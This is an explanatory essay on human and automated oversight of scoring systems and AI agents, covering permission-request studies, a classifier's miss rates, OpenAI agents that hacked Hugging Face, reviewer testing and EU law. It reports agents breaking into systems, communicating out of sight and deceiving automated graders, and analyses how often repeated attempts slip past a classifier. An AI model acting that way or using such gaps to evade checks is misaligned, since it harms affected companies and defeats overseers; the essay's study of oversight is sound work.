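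A test with a planted command provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This looks like the alert fatigue that hospitals report. But each tester saw only one planted dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

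The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and a user whose company's database was at risk might read more carefully. But even if real users were three times as vigilant, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

### Users who turn the requests off

Many users turn off some or all of the requests. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let the agent run some commands without asking, and almost all of them had rules broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that users still allowed to appear.

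Experienced users give the agent more freedom. In Anthropic's February 2026 figures, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the rise in interruptions slight.

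The reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's conclusion. The most common, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is specifically to prevent harm, so a user who interrupts often may be checking the quality of the work and paying little attention to its safety.

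The figures also don't show how a typical user changes. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to let the agent work on its own from the start.

With agents that customers built, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

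### When a classifier answers instead

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans. Under this arrangement, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking. Most other actions go to a classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested both on real actions:

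| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous, unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% |

If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first check alone would block about 860 actions, nine of them dangerous. The two checks together would block about 48, eight of them dangerous. The second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through about one more dangerous action. However, the 17% comes from only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

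In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as destructive but treated a vague request to tidy something up as permission for it.

Blocked actions rarely go to the user. The software gives the agent the reason for the block, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed, though it may also ask the user. The software prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode therefore serves more to replace most human review than to select actions for it. Under the division Raghu and colleagues proposed, Anthropic has moved nearly every action into the set that software handles alone.

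In the planted test, Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%), and the testers refused six of the 116 it allowed. If they had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen to just 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least where the classifier failed. A person who receives three requests a day might read them more carefully than these testers did, but the study had no such group.

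The evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their habits and work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, so the percentages are not comparable if the software flagged the two modes for different reasons.

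Anthropic also reports that at Gusto, a company that adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, and cites this as evidence that the classifier works. The figure may be evidence of that, but false alarms alone could also produce it. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

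### What staff did with alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes alerts on three dates.

| Alert | What staff did | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that it need not stop | OpenAI's account of the alert does not say |
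| 5 July | Found that agents had compromised an internal service and took it offline; evaluations resumed on 7 July | The same day; a rebuilt service was online about five and a half hours after staff opened a security incident |
| 19 July | Investigated and began stopping the evaluations | The same day; they found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July |

On each date, people received an alert and investigated it. Unlike the hospital doctors who clicked past medication warnings, the staff who let the evaluation continue in June had looked into the alert but misjudged what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents that alert as an early warning, but it was probably hard to interpret. Agents whose task is to exploit security flaws will look suspicious even when they stay within bounds, so a monitor will often detect hacking correctly without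 showing that anything has gone wrong.

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. But hindsight also makes this alert stand out from any others the staff were handling. Judging their decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had been false alarms.

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports that a team at OpenAI had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not grasp the significance of those messages. A reviewer who sees one alert at a time can easily miss a pattern when several teams have each seen only part of it.

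The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity again until 19 July, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

This account of the alerts comes from OpenAI. Outside investigators spent six days at its offices, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its subject as the models' behaviour. Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026) adds that OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. None of the three alert dates falls within that period.

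#### A rule for doubtful alerts

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It expects staff paged about the most serious alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing is therefore the default for these alerts, whereas in June staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation. Allegheny's requirement for a supervisor's approval tilts call workers' decisions in a similar way.

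The rule is a plan, and OpenAI has not reported how staff behave under it. OpenAI says its current monitoring, which it improved knowing what the agents had done, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is only about the software. It doesn't show what the person paged would have decided, and the June alert had reached people too.

### AI overseers that reject correct work

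If people approve too readily or respond too late, another AI model could do the reviewing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in this role. Each model read a request for a restaurant with certain qualities, such as good food at a low price, along with customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. It then had to accept or reject the recommendation, which either met every requirement or failed exactly one. When it failed one, the reviews always contained the evidence.

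The researchers presented the assistant's recommendations with no explanation, a short summary, or a detailed account of how the assistant claimed to have verified each requirement. The overseers caught over 99% of the errors even when the accounts were detailed, whereas explanations led Bansal and colleagues' participants to accept wrong answers. But the overseers' treatment of correct recommendations changed. As the accounts grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

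Suppose 10% of the recommendations are flawed and a person reviews everything this model rejects. If the model wrongly rejects 58% of sound recommendations, about 16% of the ones she reviews would be flawed. If it wrongly rejects 96%, that share falls to 10.4%, so she would learn almost nothing from a rejection. An organisation that measured only how many errors the model caught would consider it nearly perfect.

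The false rejections occurred partly because the reviews did not always identify the restaurant they described. When the researchers labelled the reviews, false rejections fell sharply but did not disappear. The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two of Anthropic's frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, barely changed their decisions. With only 19 restaurant tasks and no concealed errors, the experiment can't show how often AI overseers would reject an agent's legitimate work in practice.

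Anthropic had the opposite worry about its classifier, that an agent might persuade it to approve something dangerous, so it removes the agent's explanations and gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the classifier did worse on its test of unauthorised actions. If an explanation makes an overseer either too suspicious or too lenient, the decision depends partly on how the agent describes its work.

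### Speed, volume and agents that react

Hospital triage systems give a reviewer more cases than she can read promptly, but the cases don't usually multiply while she reads. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board during the week of the Hugging Face attack. Reid and colleagues warn that the demands on oversight can outgrow what people can handle before they have time to intervene. Their warning comes from a risk management framework, not a measurement, but the timings in OpenAI's report illustrate it. On 11 July, agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38. At 05:04, 26 minutes later, they posted Hugging Face's credentials where other agents could find them. A response that took the full hour under OpenAI's new rule would have come too late to prevent that, but well before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers at 16:07.

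An agent may also change what it does because of a review. The closest parallel among the older systems is the foster-care staff who edited their answers until the tool recommended a place with room. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent learns the reason and tries something else. Usually the new attempt is safer, according to Anthropic, which instructs the agent not to work around the block. But if an agent did make repeated attempts at the same harmful result, and the classifier missed each with a probability of 17%, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is

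1 − 0.83³ = 43%

This assumes the attempts are independent, which is pessimistic if the classifier recognises the second attempt as a version of the first. The limit of three consecutive blocks brings in a person before the agent can keep trying indefinitely.

There is some evidence that agents respond to the people or systems that judge their work. OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident sometimes tried to deceive the automated graders that scored their tasks, and found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. But automated graders decided whether those agents had succeeded, so the agents had less reason to deceive a person than they would if a person had to approve each step.

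## What makes reviewers use a triage system well?

Organisations can use the seven measures below to help reviewers follow good scores and catch bad ones. Researchers have tested three of them only on students and online volunteers, and nobody seems to have tested one of the others.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the list to what staff can read | Reviewers pick and choose among flags they cannot finish | Working organisations, without a controlled test |
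| Let reviewers adjust a score within limits | They reject a useful score because it is imperfect | Laboratory and online experiments |
| Ask for a judgement before showing the score | They accept wrong scores | Online experiments |
| Record reasons for accepting as well as rejecting | Accepting takes less effort | No known trial |
| Tell reviewers how cases turned out | They don't learn when the score fails | Online experiments, with mixed results |
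| Plant cases with known answers | Nobody can tell whether they are paying attention | Airport security, and a study with hired software testers |
| Check low-ranked cases at random | Nobody sees what the ranking misses | Tax audits in Senegal |

### Matching the list to the staff

If a system flags more cases than staff can read, as in the restaurant pilot, staff have to choose among them and may choose for convenience. An organisation can avoid this by ranking the cases and having staff read down from the top until they reach the day's capacity, instead of flagging every case above a fixed score.

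Capacity determines how many cases staff can read, but not how many are worth reading. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the top 100 included 14 of the 20 harmful ones. Suppose they were spread like this:

| Position in the ranking | Harmful cases | Precision of this group | Precision of the list so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 51–100 | 4 | 8% | 14% |
| 101–150 | 2 | 4% | 10.7% |

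If a review is worth doing whenever the chance of harm exceeds 5%, staff should stop after 100 cases. A manager who looked only at the last column might extend the list to 150, because the list's overall precision would still be twice the required level. If a review is worth doing at 3%, staff should read at least 150 cases, and an organisation that can review only 100 has too few reviewers.

The drawback of a capacity limit is that the cut-off moves, so on a busy day staff will leave unread a case they would have opened on a quiet one. That is hard to justify to anyone harmed as a result. A fixed threshold at least makes a shortage of staff visible, because unread flags pile up. An organisation that uses a capacity limit can show a shortage too, by recording the score at which staff stopped each day.

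A shorter list may make reviewers follow it more closely, but there is no direct evidence of this because neither Allegheny nor the New York organisation compared different limits. Clinicians in New York did accept more reminders when they received fewer per visit. In Allegheny, the hotline's capacity probably set the number of investigations anyway.

### Letting reviewers change the score

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can alter its forecasts slightly. In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 high-school students had ranked on a maths test. They learned that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether to use the model or rely on their own estimates. Only 32% chose the model when they had to accept its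 forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

People chose the model more often when they could change its forecasts, but the size of the permitted change hardly mattered. In a second experiment, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% by up to five and 68% by up to two. Most didn't change forecasts by the full amount allowed. Those who could move a forecast by 10 percentiles moved it by five on average.

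People who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts because more of them used it, not because they adjusted it well. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people's adjustments made forecasts worse. A tight limit on adjustments keeps that damage small. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the model were more likely to choose it again after they learned how they had done.

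*Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* reports a later experiment that replicated the main result. It also reports that giving people a say in the algorithm's design reduced their aversion much less than letting them change its output. At the fashion company Tapestry, however, employees seemed readier to accept a model that respected colleagues had helped to develop. They may have been reassured more by their colleagues' competence than by any influence of their own.

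A limit on adjustments can also block the corrections that matter most. During the software fault in Allegheny, some displayed scores were more than 12 points too low, and workers often sent those families to investigation anyway. They couldn't have done so if the county had let them change a score by only two points and had based the decision on the adjusted score. Participants in the forecasting experiments rarely had a good reason for a large change because they had the same facts as the model, but a call worker who has just spoken to a child's teacher may have one. She needs a separate way to reject the score, even if a supervisor has to approve the rejection.

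### Asking for a judgement first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace so that the meal had fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its advice and an explanation. Others saw the advice only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

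| Share who chose the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Holding back the advice recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. Judging from the averages, about 72% of people chose correctly when the AI was right and they saw its advice at once, compared with 67% when the advice was held back. If those rates held for software that was wrong only 5% of the time, holding back the advice would lower overall accuracy by about four percentage points. The gap could be due to chance, but it is a reason to save this measure for decisions where the software is often wrong or where accepting a wrong score does serious harm.

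Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three methods, so their results do not show that making a choice first works better than waiting 30 seconds. Participants handled bad advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so staff might well object to using those designs. Green and Chen tested making a judgement first on its own in an online experiment and found that it improved accuracy slightly.

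One risk is that reviewers will want to defend an answer they committed to before seeing the system's. Inspectors in the restaurant pilot wrote down where they planned to go before they saw the algorithms' picks, and then mostly kept to their plans. But no group saw the picks first, so the order may not have been the reason.

Judging every case twice also takes time. Hiding the score achieves little when software has re-ordered the queue, because reviewers know that the software ranked the top case highest.

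### Reasons and outcomes

If reviewers must explain their acceptances as well as their overrides, accepting a score is no longer the easier choice. The effort of writing down reasons, k in the earlier rule for overruling a score, would then apply to both choices and cancel out.

Explaining every decision takes a lot of writing. At a minute per explanation, a reviewer who rejects 40 scores and accepts 400 would spend 7 hours and 20 minutes on it, compared with 40 minutes if she explained only the rejections. The software could instead ask for reasons after a random tenth of decisions, which would take about 44 minutes. It would have to ask equally often about rejections and acceptances, because asking about every rejection and only a tenth of the acceptances would leave most of the imbalance in place.

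Reviewers may also stop using a score if they cannot explain why they followed it. The police analysts who had to justify acting on crime predictions that came without explanations largely abandoned them. Recording reasons for both following and overriding a score therefore makes most sense when reviewers can see enough of the case to form their own.

Telling reviewers how their cases turned out does not always make them more accurate. Green and Chen's participants became less accurate when they learned each outcome straight after the case. However, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a human-oversight framework by 20 researchers, lists feedback on past outcomes among the things that help people interpret what they see.

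Personal experience can also mislead reviewers because it covers only the cases they chose. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* describes a large platform that recommended where drivers should go. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of that place and time, or with what other drivers were doing. They might have been right to hesitate, but a driver who has always avoided a district has little idea how good it is.

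A periodic summary with a comparison would be more informative than a stream of individual results. It might read, "Of the 50 low-ranked cases you added this month, three were harmful. Of 300 low-ranked cases picked at random, two were." A reviewer would learn that her picks were harmful about nine times as often as random ones (6% against 0.7%), but less often than the top 100 cases on the list (14%). In child protection, though, outcomes may take months to emerge.

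### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can check whether reviewers read their cases by planting a case whose answer it already knows. Airports routinely use software that adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, then notifies the screener that the image was a test. Anthropic's planted command, which most of its testers approved, served the same purpose.

A fair test of reviewers needs harmful cases that the software ranks low and harmless cases that it ranks high. If every case were harmful, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

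Testing reviewers with planted cases also takes many cases. If a reviewer catches 45 of 50, her true rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%. Fifty cases are therefore enough to identify someone who is barely looking, but not to rank good reviewers.

In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) recommends testing whether officials can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it. Spatola reports that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. Testing reviewers only during training would miss this decline.

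Planted cases may become more necessary as software improves. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a more accurate AI can be a worse partner, because the people working with it have less reason to make an effort. They also see fewer real errors, so there are fewer chances to check whether they catch them.

Planted test cases use up review time, and staff may resent being tricked. Somebody has to withdraw each case before anyone acts on it, for example before a county sends an investigator to visit an invented family. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes, or become more alert because harmful cases turn up more often. Either would make the results overstate how well reviewers do in their ordinary work.

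### Checking what the ranking misses

Planted cases test the reviewer. To test the ranking, staff have to open real cases that it placed near the bottom.

Suppose the 1,000 cases in the earlier example arrive every day, and staff reserve 10 of their 100 slots for cases chosen at random from the 900 outside the top 100. Those 900 include six harmful ones. Over 30 days, staff would make 300 random checks and expect to find

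300 × 6/900 = 2 harmful cases

They would use the result to estimate how many harmful cases the ranking misses each day:

900 × 2/300 = 6

The checks take the place of 300 cases from the top of the list. If staff drop these at random from the top 100, of which 14% are harmful, they leave about 42 harmful cases unread to find two. They would miss fewer harmful cases by dropping the ten lowest-ranked of the 100 each day. In the table above, 8% of cases in the second fifty were harmful, so at that rate staff would miss 24.

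This is a lot of work for an imprecise estimate. If staff find two harmful cases in 300, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from less than one a day to about 21. There is also a 13% chance that they find none, which a manager might wrongly take as proof that the ranking misses nothing. After a year of daily checks, staff would have opened 3,650 low-ranked cases and found about 24 harmful ones, which would narrow the range to between four and nine a day.

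The checks are mostly a waste unless the organisation intends to use them to improve the model. In the first version, staff find 40 fewer harmful cases over the month. If the misses have something in common and fixing the model raises the number found each day from 14 to 15, the organisation would make up that loss in 40 days.

Staff can find more missed cases with the same number of checks by concentrating them where misses are more likely. Suppose five of the six missed cases are in the upper half of the 900 and one is in the lower half. If staff take eight of the ten daily checks from the upper half and two from the lower, they would expect to find 2.8 harmful cases in 30 days instead of two. To estimate the total number missed, they would have to estimate each half separately and add the results, because treating all 300 checks alike would suggest 8.4 missed cases a day instead of six.

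Within each half, the cases have to be chosen at random. If reviewers pick them, they will look for suspicious ones, and the organisation will learn how well reviewers find harm but not how much harm the ranking misses. It also helps if reviewers don't know which cases are checks, because they may read a file less carefully if they know the software rated it safe.

Senegal's tax administration selected 10% of its desk audits at random, so a working organisation can carry out random checks. Some organisations may not need them because they can track outcomes through other records. The Colorado researchers, for example, followed every child through hospital records, whether or not anyone had investigated the family.

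Security teams face this problem on a large scale, although the best-known figures come from vendors. The Hacker News published an article promoting a 2026 report by Intezer, which sells software that investigates security alerts. According to Intezer, its software examined more than 25 million alerts, and nearly 1% of confirmed incidents began as alerts first rated low-severity or informational.

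The article argues that security teams should therefore investigate everything. But if the vendor's figure is right, about 99% of incidents began with an alert with a higher rating, which is a rather good record. The figure does not show how many low-severity alerts a team would have to open to find one incident. The article says that 1% of a typical organisation's 450,000 yearly alerts is "roughly 54 real threats", but it is 4,500. Fifty-four would be 1% of 5,400 confirmed incidents, but the article does not say a typical organisation has that many.

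Intezer reports that its scans found active infections on 2,600 computers, and that other security software had already labeled the threat as resolved on 51% of them. If that is accurate, teams' random checks should include cases that software has closed.

### What to measure besides overrides

Managers often watch the override rate because it is easy to count. However, it is uninformative because it mixes a reviewer's ability to recognise wrong scores with her willingness to override them. Gaube and colleagues help explain this problem by comparing an overseer's task to signal detection, in which a person tells a faint signal from noise.

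Let h be the share of wrong scores that a reviewer overrules, and m the share of right scores that she overrules by mistake. The standard measure of her ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(h) − z(m)

where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Someone who overrules right and wrong scores equally often has a d′ of 0.

The table applies this to three invented reviewers, who each handle 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong.

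| Reviewer | Wrong scores overruled | Right scores overruled | Override rate | d′ | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to override | 80 | 90 | 17% | 2.1 | 110 |
| Reluctant to override | 40 | 9 | 4.9% | 2.1 | 69 |
| Overrides at random | 17 | 153 | 17% | 0 | 236 |

The first reviewer is discerning and the third is guessing, even though they have the same override rate. The second is as discerning as the first, although one of them overrides more than three times as often as the other.

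Discernment is not enough either. A reviewer who accepted every score would make 100 wrong decisions, fewer than the first reviewer, because right scores are so common that overruling even 10% of them adds 90 errors. But if accepting a wrong score did three times as much harm as overruling a right one, the first reviewer would be the best of the three. Her errors would count as 150 (20 × 3 + 90), compared with 189 for the second reviewer and 300 for the one who accepted everything.

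To calculate any of this, an organisation needs to know which scores were wrong. Planted cases provide some of that information, and random checks provide more.

An agency should also find out what reviewers would have decided without the score. Before Allegheny's tool existed, workers investigated 58% of the reports that would have carried the mandatory label. They investigated 66% of those that displayed it afterwards, so the label may have changed only about eight decisions in 100. An agency could keep checking this by hiding the score on a small random share of cases and comparing the decisions, though reviewers would have to decide those cases without the score.

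Harm is the most important measure. Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm from a system less likely or less severe. If a hotline's investigations did not help children, it could meet every other target without reducing harm to them.

All of these figures will soon become unreliable if managers use them to reward or punish individual reviewers. A reviewer who knows that her boss considers a 2% override rate suspicious can easily reach 5% by rejecting a few borderline scores. Another might do the same because she doesn't want her colleagues to think she lets a computer decide.

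### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many that score people. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it in any particular case, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police, migration and border work where this would be disproportionate under the law.

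These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the leasing industry group Leaseurope, but the EU postponed them in July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

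Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system, but it doesn't require them to do so well. A provider could give reviewers clear instructions and an override button, and they might still catch only 5% of errors. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Skitka's students knew that their automated aid could fail, and still followed many of its wrong recommendations. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for putting too little emphasis on what overseers themselves must do. The final Act partly addresses this in Article 26, which requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

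An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (the EU's main privacy law), already covers some scores. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect a person. Such decisions are allowed only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. An organisation might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off each decision.

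In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could have been left without protection, because only the lender would have counted as making a decision, and it might not have been able to explain the score as the agency could.

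The ruling makes a score's influence a legal question, but the court set no percentage threshold for when a lender draws strongly on one. A high adherence rate would be some evidence of strong influence, but the Allegheny figures show that people can agree with a score they have never seen. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would give a lender much better evidence.

### Do oversight rules make bad tools acceptable?

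Ben Green, who ran the experiments with Chen, doubts that such rules protect people. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as spotting a wrong score, and that the policies legitimise flawed tools by creating a false sense of security. An agency can answer criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

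Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Gaube and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They cite Green's paper when they say that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and they warn that giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm creates an illusion of control. But they treat this mainly as a design problem. In their framework, the person handling each case is only one layer of oversight. Others watch for patterns across many cases and can retrain or suspend the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. A reviewer who sees one wrong score may be unable to tell that the model has deteriorated, but an analyst with a year of random checks might be able to.

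Adding layers of oversight can create new problems. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that its two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The Act's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match could have the same weakness. Gaube and colleagues used the framework to think through the arrangements for four kinds of system, but did not measure whether it reduced harm.

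Another reply to Green is that people sometimes oversee algorithms well. Allegheny's call workers caught many scores that were too low, and in the Colorado trial, children came to less harm when teams could see a score they were free to disregard. These results are evidence against the claim that people are generally incapable of oversight, but they are consistent with Green's proposal that agencies produce evidence of this kind before they rely on human oversight. Without a trial like Colorado's, an agency could not tell whether its reviewers were more like the Colorado teams or the bail judges, most of whom did worse than their algorithm when they overruled it.
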